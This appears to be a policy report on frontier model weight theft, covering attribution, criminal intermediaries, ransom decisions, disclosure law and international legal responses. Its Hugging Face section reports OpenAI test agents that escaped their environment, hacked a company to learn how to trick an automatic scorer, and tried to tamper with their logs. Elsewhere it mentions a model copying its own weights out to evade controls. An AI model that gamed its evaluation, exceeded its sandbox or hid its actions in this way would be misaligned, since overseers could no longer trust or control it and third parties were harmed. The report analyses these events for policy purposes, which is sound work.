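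That March, the security company Kaspersky showed that the most persuasive clue pointing to North Korea was a forgery. The clue, a hidden record of the tools used to build the program, matched earlier North Korean malware but not the code it was attached to. The Washington Post had already reported that American intelligence blamed Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. Russia had a motive, because a doping scandal had forced its athletes to compete under a neutral flag. In October 2020 the United States charged six GRU officers over this and other attacks.

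The forgery did not protect the GRU for long, but false flags may be aimed at the public rather than at intelligence services. The Cipher Brief suggests that they can work by undermining public confidence in attribution, and with it the political will to respond. According to SC Magazine, Kevin Mandia, head of Mandiant, has argued that states tend to avoid false flags because none wants everyone else to use them. Olympic Destroyer shows that states do not always hold back, and the temptation would be greater with a frontier model, since a third state could take the weights and leave the United States and China to quarrel over the theft.

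In the worked example, the tool was strong evidence because investigators would seldom find it if A were innocent. If other states could easily copy it, and it appeared in 60 per cent of thefts by others rather than 20 per cent, the probability of A's guilt would fall from 90 to 76 per cent. Evidence that is hard to fake, such as an intercepted order, deserves more weight than a familiar piece of code.

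### Sony and the limits of public proof

In November 2014 hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures and published its emails and unreleased films. The studio had made a comedy about assassinating North Korea's leader. The FBI blamed North Korea on 19 December, less than four weeks later. It cited similarities to earlier North Korean malware and overlaps in internet addresses, and said it had to withhold other evidence to protect its sources. Several security researchers were unconvinced, and some suspected a former employee.

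The government imposed sanctions in early January anyway. Days later the FBI's director said the hackers had sometimes failed to hide internet addresses that only North Koreans used. The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, which would explain why officials were so sure. In 2018, nearly four years after the attack, prosecutors published a detailed complaint against a North Korean programmer. Rob Joyce of the NSA later cited Sony as a case in which a White House accusation meant "100 percent" confidence, according to SC Magazine.

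Sceptics in December 2014 had reasonable doubts, because they had seen only the weaker part of the evidence. Governments often offer the public even less. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* notes that the official US statement of October 2016 blaming Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee contained no evidence. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank, found that only some official attributions mention evidence and that few give a level of confidence or likelihood. If the best proof of a model theft came from a source inside the thief's laboratory, the victim would face the same choice between persuading outsiders and protecting the source.

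### The September 2026 advisory on distillation

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the civilian agency that helps defend American networks) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting capabilities from American models since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies collected billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, partly through resellers that disguised where the requests came from. The agencies also alleged links between particular models, for example that Moonshot trained Kimi-K3 on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

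The agencies made specific allegations but published little of their evidence. Their entry on DeepSeek cites one source, the company's own technical report, and only for its stated training costs. It includes no account records or intercepted messages tying DeepSeek to the requests. Some of the dates are also inconsistent. The agencies list American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, well after R1's release that January. DeepSeek kept updating V3, which might explain why the later models are listed, but not why the agencies gave that period. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download.

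These slips do not make the central accusation false, and Anthropic had already made similar claims about Chinese laboratories based on its own account data. But they make it easy for the accused to attack the whole document, and they would matter much more if a government relied on it to justify sanctions.

The agencies wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". If "likely" has its standard intelligence meaning, the agencies saw a 20 to 45 per cent chance that the government did not know. The phrase does not mean that Beijing ordered the campaigns, paid for them or received the results. It also leaves unclear which officials knew, and when. It covers six companies at once, although the government might have known about only some of them. Whether a state is legally responsible for conduct it tolerates is a separate question. The advisory therefore supports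 action against the companies better than action against the Chinese state, though it is not evidence that anyone stole weights. Its immediate recommendations are milder than either kind of action: American developers should detect suspicious use, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers and share information.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an autonomous system of AI agents that had carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend. The company had used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events within hours, but it still did not know which model had powered the agents or who was behind them. It reported the intrusion to the police. Its chief executive later said the company had suspected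 a leading AI developer because the agents were so sophisticated (Alspach, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, 2026).

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills and had not meant them to leave the test environment. At first, OpenAI did not know they were responsible either. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on 17 July, received an internal alert on 19 July, found evidence that it was responsible the next day and announced this on 21 July. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools had flagged suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June, but staff decided not to stop the test, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026).

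The motive took longer to establish than the culprit. OpenAI (2026) first said that the models were looking for the solutions to the test. In August, after examining the agents' records, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents could already produce the answers. The agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as legitimate. They had also tried to tamper with the logs of their actions. An analyst who assumed that a human had chosen the target would probably not have guessed any of this.

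The agents downloaded private code and obtained credentials. Nobody has described the incident as a theft of frontier weights, but after such a theft a government would have to consider whether AI agents had acted without human orders. If the agents had come from a Chinese laboratory and copied an American model, investigators could have traced them correctly to that laboratory and still been wrong to conclude that Beijing, or any person, had ordered the copying. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had also found their models hacking real systems during tests, so the incident was not isolated.

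Hugging Face learned the truth within five days of its disclosure because OpenAI investigated itself and admitted what it had found. A laboratory in a rival state might be afraid to admit such a thing, and Washington might not believe it if it did. Asking privately before retaliating would still have little downside, and an offer to open the laboratory's records would be more credible than a denial.

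## What if the thief is a criminal group, a contractor or a front company?

A rival government may end up running a stolen model that its own spies did not steal. It could have hired a contractor to copy the weights, or used a front company, which looks like a private business but takes orders from an intelligence service. A criminal group might steal the weights while based in a country whose police leave it alone as long as it attacks only foreigners. An independent gang might steal the weights first and look for a government buyer later, or threaten to publish them unless the owner pays.

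Hackers can move between crime and work for a state. In 2013, European police arrested Alexsey Belan, a hacker wanted in the United States, but he escaped to Russia. According to a 2017 US indictment, two Russian intelligence officers used him to break into Yahoo instead of detaining him. He allegedly also searched Yahoo accounts for gift cards and credit card numbers to make money for himself.

### How Chinese agencies buy stolen data

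In February 2024 an anonymous leaker posted hundreds of files from i-Soon, a Chinese security company, on the software-sharing site GitHub. They included contracts, sales material and employees' messages. A year later US prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers*, i-Soon sold or offered stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of that ministry and the Ministry of State Security. Its price was between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. i-Soon hacked some targets at a bureau's request and others on its own initiative, looking for a customer afterward.

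Prosecutors also charged Yin Kecheng, a hacker, and Zhou Shuai, a data broker who allegedly used i-Soon to sell some of what Yin stole. Only some of the pair's customers had links to the Chinese government. But the U.S. Department of the Treasury reported in *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker* that in 2020 Zhou appeared to be working from a list of wanted data, including telecommunications and border-crossing records. The department said the list "almost certainly" came from Chinese intelligence services.

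A frontier model could be sold the same way, though for far more than an inbox. A provincial bureau would probably need approval from above to buy one, so national leaders would be more likely to know about it.

No court has tested these allegations, because all 12 defendants were at large when prosecutors announced the charges. The i-Soon defendants are charged with conspiring to hack computers and commit wire fraud, according to *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). A jury could convict them without deciding which intrusions the state had ordered. Prosecutors named two police officers but nobody from the Ministry of State Security, which was also an i-Soon customer. If prosecutors proved their whole case, they would tie those two officers to certain hacks but would not show that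 leaders in Beijing had approved them.

### When the theft counts as the state's own

The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, set out rules for when a state is responsible for someone's conduct. A state is responsible for its own agencies and officials, even when they exceed their orders. It remains responsible when its intelligence officers act through a front company. In 2021, for example, the United States accused officers of the Hainan branch of China's Ministry of State Security of setting up a technology company, Hainan Xiandun, to hide a hacking campaign. A state is responsible for a private hacker's conduct only if the hacker acted on its instructions or under its direction or control.

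The International Court of Justice interpreted control narrowly in *Nicaragua v. United States* in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held it responsible for that support but not for the rebels' abuses, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the rebels committed them. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser "overall control" test for organised armed groups, which a state can meet by helping to plan a group's operations in general. The International Court of Justice reaffirmed its own test in 2007. Under that test, China would not be responsible for every i-Soon hack just because it was a regular customer, but it would be responsible if it ordered i-Soon to copy a particular laboratory's weights, even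 if i-Soon chose the method.

A shopping list like Zhou's is harder to classify. A list that named a laboratory's unreleased model would look much like an instruction to steal that model, but a general request for information about American AI probably would not.

A state that merely tolerates thieves may breach a different duty, that of due diligence. In 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. France, Germany and the Netherlands regard this as a binding rule in cyberspace. The United States and the United Kingdom doubt that state practice has yet made it one. UN members endorsed a similar norm in 2015, but it is voluntary. The United States would therefore struggle to accuse China of breaking a rule that the United States does not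 clearly accept. Where the duty does apply, a state can meet it by making reasonable efforts to stop the thieves, even if those efforts fail.

| Thief | Is a state responsible for the theft? | Evidence that would matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Yes, if the state ordered the theft or controlled the operation | Orders or contracts from before the theft |
| Front company | Yes, if state officers ran the theft | Who hires, pays and directs the staff |
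| Criminal group that the state tolerates | No, but the state may have breached a duty to act | Proof that officials knew and did nothing |
| Independent gang that sells to a state | No, unless the state asked for the weights beforehand | Dates of the first contact and the payment |
| Gang that extorts the owner or publishes the weights | Normally no | Any earlier dealings with officials |

A state is legally responsible only if the theft itself also broke international law, and it is uncertain whether espionage does. A government can arrest a hacker or sanction a broker under its own laws without proving any of this.

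### Acting before a resale

Until a criminal group sells the stolen weights, it may hold every copy, and police could in principle seize them all. After a sale, the buyer would still have the model even if police arrested the thieves and seized their machines. Investigators should therefore find the thieves and the machines holding the weights before trying to establish whether a state was involved.

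Hackers for hire are often easier to reach than military officers, because they rent servers, use middlemen and sometimes travel. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced the i-Soon charges in March 2025, it said courts had authorised the seizure of the web domain i-Soon used for advertising and of servers Yin used for hacking. That July, Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, whom American prosecutors accuse of taking part in the Exchange attacks while working for a Chinese contractor. A thief who needs to store terabytes of weights might also rent storage in a country that cooperates with the victim, where a court could order the hosting company to preserve the evidence and cut off access. Even then, police could not be sure they had found the only copy.

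Sanctions on brokers tend to come after the stolen goods have been sold. Peter Williams, an executive at an American defence contractor, stole eight components of secret hacking tools over three years and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. The sales cost his employer $35 million, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. On the same day the United States sanctioned the broker, Operation Zero, whose advertised customers include the Russian government. It was the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law against trade-secret theft, as King & Spalding noted in *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions may deter other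 brokers and their banks, but Operation Zero had already resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*.

If the gang is out of reach, the victim's government can press the country where its members live. After criminals shut down a major American fuel pipeline in 2021, President Biden urged President Putin to act against such groups. In January 2022 Russia's security service detained 14 alleged members of REvil, a gang that extorted companies by locking their files, and said it had acted at Washington's request. Cooperation collapsed soon after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

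Pressing a rival government to arrest the thieves could backfire when they have stolen a model. If Washington asked Beijing to arrest a gang, it would have to reveal that the gang had the weights, and Chinese intelligence could then take them. Belan's case shows that a state may prefer to use a wanted hacker rather than arrest him. Washington should first try seizures in friendly countries. It should approach a rival government only if it believes that officials there already know about the theft or are about to buy the weights.

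### The Fireworks breaches

Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company, suffered two breaches in October 2026. It sells access to open models, whose weights anyone can download, and stores data and models for its customers. In the first breach, intruders used the company's internal credentials to reach passwords and digital keys that customers had stored with it. Fireworks initially said it had no evidence that the intruders had reached customers' models or datasets, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026). On 9 November it said the intruders had obtained account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights.

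"Incomplete" could mean that the models were only partly trained, in which case they may still run, or that the intruders got only part of each file, which may be useless. Fireworks has not reported the theft of a complete model or of any weights belonging to a leading developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

On 24 October an intruder entered Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider and obtained more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, cites a person familiar with the matter who put the number of files at tens of thousands, some containing customer data. Fireworks said it does not store payment card numbers and had found no effect on its inference service or two other products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026).

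The damage spread to other companies. Uber said hackers had used stolen Fireworks credentials to take drivers' licence details, and its notices in three states listed 7,870 people (Stan, 2026, *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*). The software company Notion said the attackers had accessed AI chat transcripts from fewer than 1 per cent of its customers' workspaces. Fireworks discovered on 6 October that its credentials were being misused, but someone used them to read Uber's data the next day, and Uber did not hear from Fireworks until 9 October.

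The criminal group that Fireworks blamed sells stolen access to AI models. Greig reported that, according to Google's investigators, some gangs in this trade specialise in breaking in and pass the access to others to resell. A gang that stole a frontier model might find a broker just as easily. The laboratory should therefore alert the authorities as soon as it suspects a theft, even before it knows exactly what the thief took.

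### Should the owner pay an extortionist?

A company that pays a thief to delete stolen model weights has only the thief's promise that they will be deleted, whereas a company that pays criminals to unlock its files can test whether the key works. PowerSchool, which makes software for schools, paid hackers who had stolen student records in December 2024, and they sent a video that supposedly showed them deleting the data. The following May, extortionists used the same data to threaten school districts. When British police seized the LockBit gang's servers in 2024, they found data from victims who had already paid.

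The company may want to pay anyway. Suppose publication of the weights would cost it $5 billion, and a payment of $50 million would lower the chance of publication only from 60 to 50 per cent. The payment would still reduce the company's expected loss by $500 million, ten times the amount paid. A gang that extorts many victims also has some reason to keep its word, because future victims won't pay if it doesn't.

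This calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. The payment would finance further attacks and show other criminals what a frontier model is worth. It could also help the gang sell the weights to a state, because a secret buyer would pay more for an unpublished model than for one anybody can download. The company might see no leak and conclude that the gang had kept its promise, even though a foreign military was running the copy. An American company could also face civil penalties for paying a gang under US sanctions, even if it did not know who the gang was.

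Publication of the stolen model would be worse in other ways, because every government and criminal could obtain it at once and pressure on any single state would achieve little. Meta sent takedown requests after the weights of its LLaMA model leaked in 2023, but copies continued to circulate.

The best argument for paying is that it might buy time. If the model is good at finding software flaws, a few months' delay could let companies fix the most dangerous ones. Negotiations also give police a chance to identify the gang, and payments can leave a trail. In 2021 the FBI recovered about $2.3 million of the $4.4 million ransom that Colonial Pipeline had paid. A government could reasonably permit a payment for those purposes if police were involved from the start and the sanctions authorities approved. It should still assume that the gang has kept a copy and may already have sold one.

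## Should the victim make the theft public?

A laboratory that finds its model's weights have been stolen could tell its government within hours and tell nobody else for months. The government, allied states, other laboratories, investors and the public would use the news differently, and they don't all need the same details.

The victim should tell its government first, because the government can have intelligence services and police look for the copy. Other laboratories may have the same intruder in their networks, and an allied state may have the stolen file on machines in its territory. Both need the technical signs of the intrusion, but not necessarily the name of the model. Investors need to know whether the theft affects the value of the company's shares. Most of the public could do little with the news, but people who maintain widely used software would need a warning if the stolen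 model were good at finding flaws in it.

Laboratories still lack a dependable way to warn one another. In *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports as the second most important work in AI security, behind a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI.

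### Which rules would force disclosure?

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | Does it cover a theft of weights that has injured nobody? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rule (Form 8-K, Item 1.05) | A listed company decides that a cyber incident is material | Four business days after that decision, unless the attorney general allows a delay | Investors and the public | Yes, if the theft is material |
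| California's SB 53 | Theft of weights that causes death or bodily injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | The state's emergency services office | Normally no |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same as in California | 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger | An office in the state's financial regulator | Normally no |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | Five days | The EU's AI Office | Probably, but the wording is open to dispute |

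Of these rules, only the securities rule requires a public announcement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, adopted it in 2023. The rule already applied to Google's parent company, Microsoft and Meta, and it has applied to Anthropic since the company listed its shares in November 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares, and described both companies as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were safe. News of a theft would undermine both claims, so a company has a motive to play it down.

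An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company may investigate before deciding whether an incident is material, but it must not delay the decision unreasonably. The SEC expects companies to consider harm to their reputation and competitiveness as well as lost sales, so a theft by a foreign military laboratory could be material even if the laboratory would never offer the model to customers. For a company whose value depends on a few models, the theft of its best one would almost certainly be material, but the theft of an old one might not be.

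The SEC filing must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company. It does not have to name the culprit or give technical details that would hamper the response. The attorney general can delay the filing by up to 30 days if disclosure is found to pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The attorney general can then extend the delay by up to 30 days, and by up to 60 more in extraordinary circumstances. Any longer delay needs the SEC's approval. AT&T received two such delays in 2024 after hackers stole call records covering nearly all its mobile customers. It learned of the theft in April and announced it in July.

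Five banking associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to abolish the requirement, and SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (April 2026) cited their petition. Critics say the rule forces companies to disclose attacks before containing them, and that extortionists use it to threaten victims. In November 2023, one gang complained to the SEC that a company it had attacked had failed to report the attack.

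SB 53 and the RAISE Act both contain a large exception in their coverage of weight theft. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law, counts exfiltration of a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A foreign laboratory could therefore use a stolen model for a year without the developer having to report the theft. The 24-hour deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so it doesn't close this gap.

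New York's law originally went further than California's. As signed in December 2025, it required developers to report the theft of weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm, according to the National Law Review. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March 2026 brought the law into line with California's. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same injury condition as California's SB 53.

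Theft by an AI agent might be an exception under both laws. They cover a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A developer might therefore have to report a model that copied its own weights out of the laboratory, even if no one had been hurt. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and can pass them to the federal government. They also forbid developers to make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore keep quiet about most thefts, but it would take a legal risk by continuing to praise the security of its weights.

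The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which sets out how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to covering a theft that has hurt nobody. It defines exfiltration to include the transfer of weights by "an unauthorised actor", and a developer must report even a reasonable suspicion. But the five-day deadline applies when the "involvement" of the developer's model led to the breach, and when a human hacker copies a model, the model doesn't cause the breach. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which overrides the code's wording, also requires a consequence such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. The Act's *Recital 115* likewise ties reporting to incidents caused by a model's development or use, and mentions theft only as something developers should guard against. A cautious developer would report the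 theft anyway, since the code was evidently written with thefts by outsiders in mind.

The code is voluntary, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Reporting does not amount to an admission of wrongdoing, and the duties apply throughout a model's life, not just after release, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The code lets developers redact their routine reports on a model where their own country's national security laws require it, but it allows redactions from incident reports only to comply with EU law. The US attorney general can delay the securities filing but not the European deadline. The US government might therefore want to keep a theft secret when an American company is due to report it to the EU. The US and the EU should agree in advance on how to handle such a report.

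### OpenAI's breach in 2023

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company built and kept its models. Executives told employees at a meeting that April and informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

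The New York Times revealed the breach at OpenAI in July 2024, more than a year after it happened. It also reported that Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee, had written to the board after the breach to warn that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him over a separate leak. He called the dismissal politically motivated, which the company denied.

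The case for a public announcement was modest, since nobody had stolen a model or customers' data. The decision not to call the FBI is harder to defend. Private hackers sell to governments, as the i-Soon files showed the following year, and the FBI was better placed than OpenAI to judge whether this hacker had a government customer. Even if SB 53 had been in force, it would not have required a report, because nobody was hurt.

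### The case for publicity

A public warning reaches victims that the laboratory doesn't know about. In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and had targeted at least 20 other large companies, most of which never identified themselves. In December 2020 FireEye announced that it had been breached, and five days later it revealed that the hackers had used SolarWinds' software. Thousands of other organisations could then check their networks. FireEye's shares fell sharply after the first announcement but more than recovered within weeks. Going public therefore need not ruin a company, although FireEye sold security services and could present the discovery as proof of its skill.

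Publicity also makes it easier to build a coalition. Allies can examine secret evidence privately, but they cannot publicly condemn a theft the victim refuses to acknowledge. Sanctions are also hard to impose in secret, because banks and suppliers must know whom to avoid. If the United States sanctioned a laboratory but gave only a vague explanation, other governments would have less reason to do the same. When US agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September 2026, they gave other developers the companies' names and described the conduct to look for.

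If the government hides every theft, voters and legislators cannot tell whether laboratories are protecting their models adequately, and companies that neglect security face fewer consequences. This is a reason to disclose thefts eventually, but not necessarily in the first week.

### The case for secrecy

Announcing the theft can endanger the source that revealed it, even if the victim publishes none of the evidence. It might also help the thief by confirming that the stolen model is genuine, for example if a gang is trying to sell it to a government.

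Keeping the theft secret also gives investigators time to watch the thief. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer managing computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, noticed an intruder and decided to observe him rather than lock him out. Stoll later planted fake military files to keep him connected long enough for engineers to trace the call. The trace led to Markus Hess, a West German who was selling what he found to the KGB. Stoll watched for most of a year, during which Hess also broke into military computers. A laboratory whose weights are still leaving its network can't wait that long. Once the thief has a complete copy, though, watching risks less and may show where the copy went.

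Governments may also stay silent to keep a dispute from growing. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson examines why rivals often conceal clashes that both sides know about. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought American pilots over North Korea. The Soviet government disguised its aircraft and kept them away from the front line. American intelligence intercepted the pilots' radio conversations in Russian, but the US government did not publicize what it knew. Carson argues that exposure would have increased domestic pressure for a wider war, and that the secrecy helped each government see that the other wanted to keep the fighting limited.

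By the same reasoning, Washington might protest privately to Beijing about a stolen model so that both governments could settle the matter without appearing weak. But copying a file is less provocative than killing pilots, and the disclosure of the OPM breach in 2015 did not force President Obama to retaliate severely. Domestic pressure would be a stronger reason for secrecy if someone had used the stolen model in a damaging attack.

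Publicity might encourage other thieves. Carson and Allison Carnegie argued in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that exposing a violation can weaken a rule by showing other states that violations are more common than they thought. If a victim announced that a state had stolen a frontier model, every intelligence service would learn that it could be done. A visible penalty might offset that effect, so a government that has no response ready has more reason to delay the announcement.

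A private protest can fail too. In September 2016 President Obama privately told President Putin to stop interfering in the American election. The United States publicly blamed Russia a month later, and WikiLeaks continued to publish stolen emails. A theft is also hard to keep secret once a laboratory's employees, board and outside investigators know about it. OpenAI's breach stayed out of the press for more than a year, but a listed company would find it much harder to hide the loss of its best model for that long.

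Secrecy is most useful in the first weeks, while investigators are tracing the copy and other laboratories are privately checking their networks. After that, the government should have to justify each further delay by naming a source it still needs to protect or an operation still under way. It should disclose the theft without delay if people need to act to protect themselves.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

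Anthropic and OpenAI have had to decide how much to reveal about security flaws they discovered. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other attacks in detail because neither affected any system in use.

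In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) recount how the news came out in stages and caused considerable confusion. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, which turned out to be unrelated. On Wednesday the NSA called for faster encryption upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies backed the call, while officials said in a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrencies plunged, and even security experts struggled to judge the danger. Saturday's announcement was partly an attempt to calm people.

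When the companies announced the cryptographic weaknesses, they advised the public to move to newer encryption standards without explaining how to exploit the weaknesses. A warning about a stolen model could likewise list the flaws software companies should fix first, without describing the intrusion or the evidence against the thief. Unlike the cryptography announcement, though, it would alert a culprit, who would learn that the victim knows about the theft. A vague warning would also prompt reporters and investors to guess which laboratory had lost what. The laboratory and the government should agree on one statement before either says anything in public, and have it ready in case the story leaks.

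## Which responses does international law permit?

A government can always respond to a theft with retorsion, meaning acts that are unfriendly but lawful, such as expelling diplomats or ending an aid programme. It may also take countermeasures, which temporarily break one of its own obligations to the thief's state, but only if that state broke international law first. Military force is subject to separate and much stricter rules. The victim's options therefore depend first on whether copying a model's weights breaks international law, and states disagree about that.

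### Is the theft itself unlawful?

Hacking into a company is a crime in most countries, but no general rule of international law forbids states to spy on one another in peacetime. The best-known study of how the law applies to cyber operations is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding work that a group of legal experts wrote for a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia. In Rule 32 the experts concluded that peacetime cyber espionage "does not per se violate international law", although the method used might. For example, if thieves damaged a laboratory's computers while stealing a model, the damage could be unlawful even if the copying was not. Most of the experts also denied that an operation becomes lawful just because it is espionage, according to Cyber Law Toolkit's *Peacetime cyber espionage*. A minority thought that spying could be an exception to some prohibitions.

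A model's commercial value makes little legal difference. The 2015 pledges against commercial cyber theft were not legally binding. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit, the prevailing view is that customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding, does not ban economic espionage. Lawyers also disagree about whether the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property protects companies' secrets from foreign governments.

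The best argument that the theft is unlawful relies on sovereignty, a state's exclusive authority over its own territory. A foreign agent may not enter a country and search an office without permission, so perhaps a foreign agency may not enter its computers from abroad either. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts states into three camps. One, which includes France and the 55-member African Union, regards any unauthorised access to computers on another state's territory as a breach. Another, which includes most Western governments, thinks an intrusion breaches sovereignty only if it causes physical damage, stops something from working or interferes with a function that belongs to government.

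Kurosaki's third camp wants to keep more freedom to operate in other states' networks. The UK government stated in *Application of international law to states’ conduct in cyberspace* (2021) that the general concept of sovereignty creates no separate rule for cyberspace. It relies instead on the ban on intervention, which forbids states to coerce each other over matters that each may decide freely. The United States has not committed itself to a separate sovereignty rule. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit, it has said that remote operations on another state's computers do not automatically break international law, especially when they have little or no effect there.

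France and the African Union could call the copying of a model's weights a breach of international law. Most Western governments would struggle to do so under their own test, because copying damages nothing. The ban on intervention probably doesn't cover the theft either. In a 2022 speech, *International Law in Future Frontiers*, Suella Braverman, then the UK's attorney general, contrasted coercion with routine information-gathering, but she defined coercion broadly, to include depriving a state of control over its own affairs. Kurosaki still considers weight theft outside the ban, because the victim's government loses an asset but does not have to change any decision.

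### Is state opinion moving?

In April 2024, Austria took a stricter line on espionage than most governments. In a statement reproduced in Cyber Law Toolkit's *National position of Austria (2024)* (2024), it said that "industrial cyber espionage against corporations" may violate a state's sovereignty, but did not explain when. Its example is a hack that forces a foreign ministry to shut down its whole system and set up a temporary one. A state would have a stronger claim if a theft forced a laboratory to do the same than if the laboratory carried on working.

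Just Security's *Austria's Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law* observes that spying on a company does not interfere with government functions and usually causes no damage. Austria therefore seems close to the African Union's view, though it gave no reason for treating industrial spying differently from other harmless intrusions. Canada, New Zealand and the United States take the opposite position on pure espionage, which most governments' published statements do not mention.

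Kurosaki argues that the law is moving towards a ban on any unauthorised access, and that AI may speed this up. Governments that wanted freedom to hack others now have models they want to protect. The Biden administration, for example, put export controls on advanced model weights on national security grounds, although Washington rescinded them in May 2025. After the OPM breach in 2015, a former director of the CIA and NSA called such spying "honorable espionage work". Kurosaki thinks that attitude is harder to defend when the thief takes a capability rather than information about one. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) similarly concludes that the African Union's statement makes the older view very difficult to sustain.

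These arguments rest more on what governments say than on what they do, and governments still hack one another's networks. Kurosaki replies that breaking a rule does not weaken it if the state denies the act instead of claiming a right to do it. China, for instance, denied the OPM breach. But a government may deny spying to avoid embarrassment, whether or not it thinks spying is unlawful. A ban on unauthorised access has growing support but is not yet settled law.

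If the United States argued that international law bans cyber espionage, it could quote China's statement that no state should engage in "ICT-enabled espionage", including the theft of important data. It would also be conceding that much of the NSA's work abroad is unlawful. If the theft did not breach international law, the United States could still use retorsion, but it would have no right to take countermeasures.

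### What countermeasures are for

If the theft breached international law and a state was responsible for it, directly or through a proxy, the victim state could take countermeasures. The International Law Commission set out the conditions in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). A countermeasure must aim to make the responsible state comply with its obligations, not to punish it. Once the thieves have copied the weights, there may be no continuing breach to stop, because lasting effects do not turn a completed act into a continuing one.

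The thief's state would still owe reparation. It would have to restore the earlier situation as far as possible, presumably by deleting every copy, and compensate for any remaining loss, including proven lost profits. The victim's negligence could reduce the reparation owed, so a laboratory with poor security might recover less. The victim could continue its countermeasures only until the other state complied.

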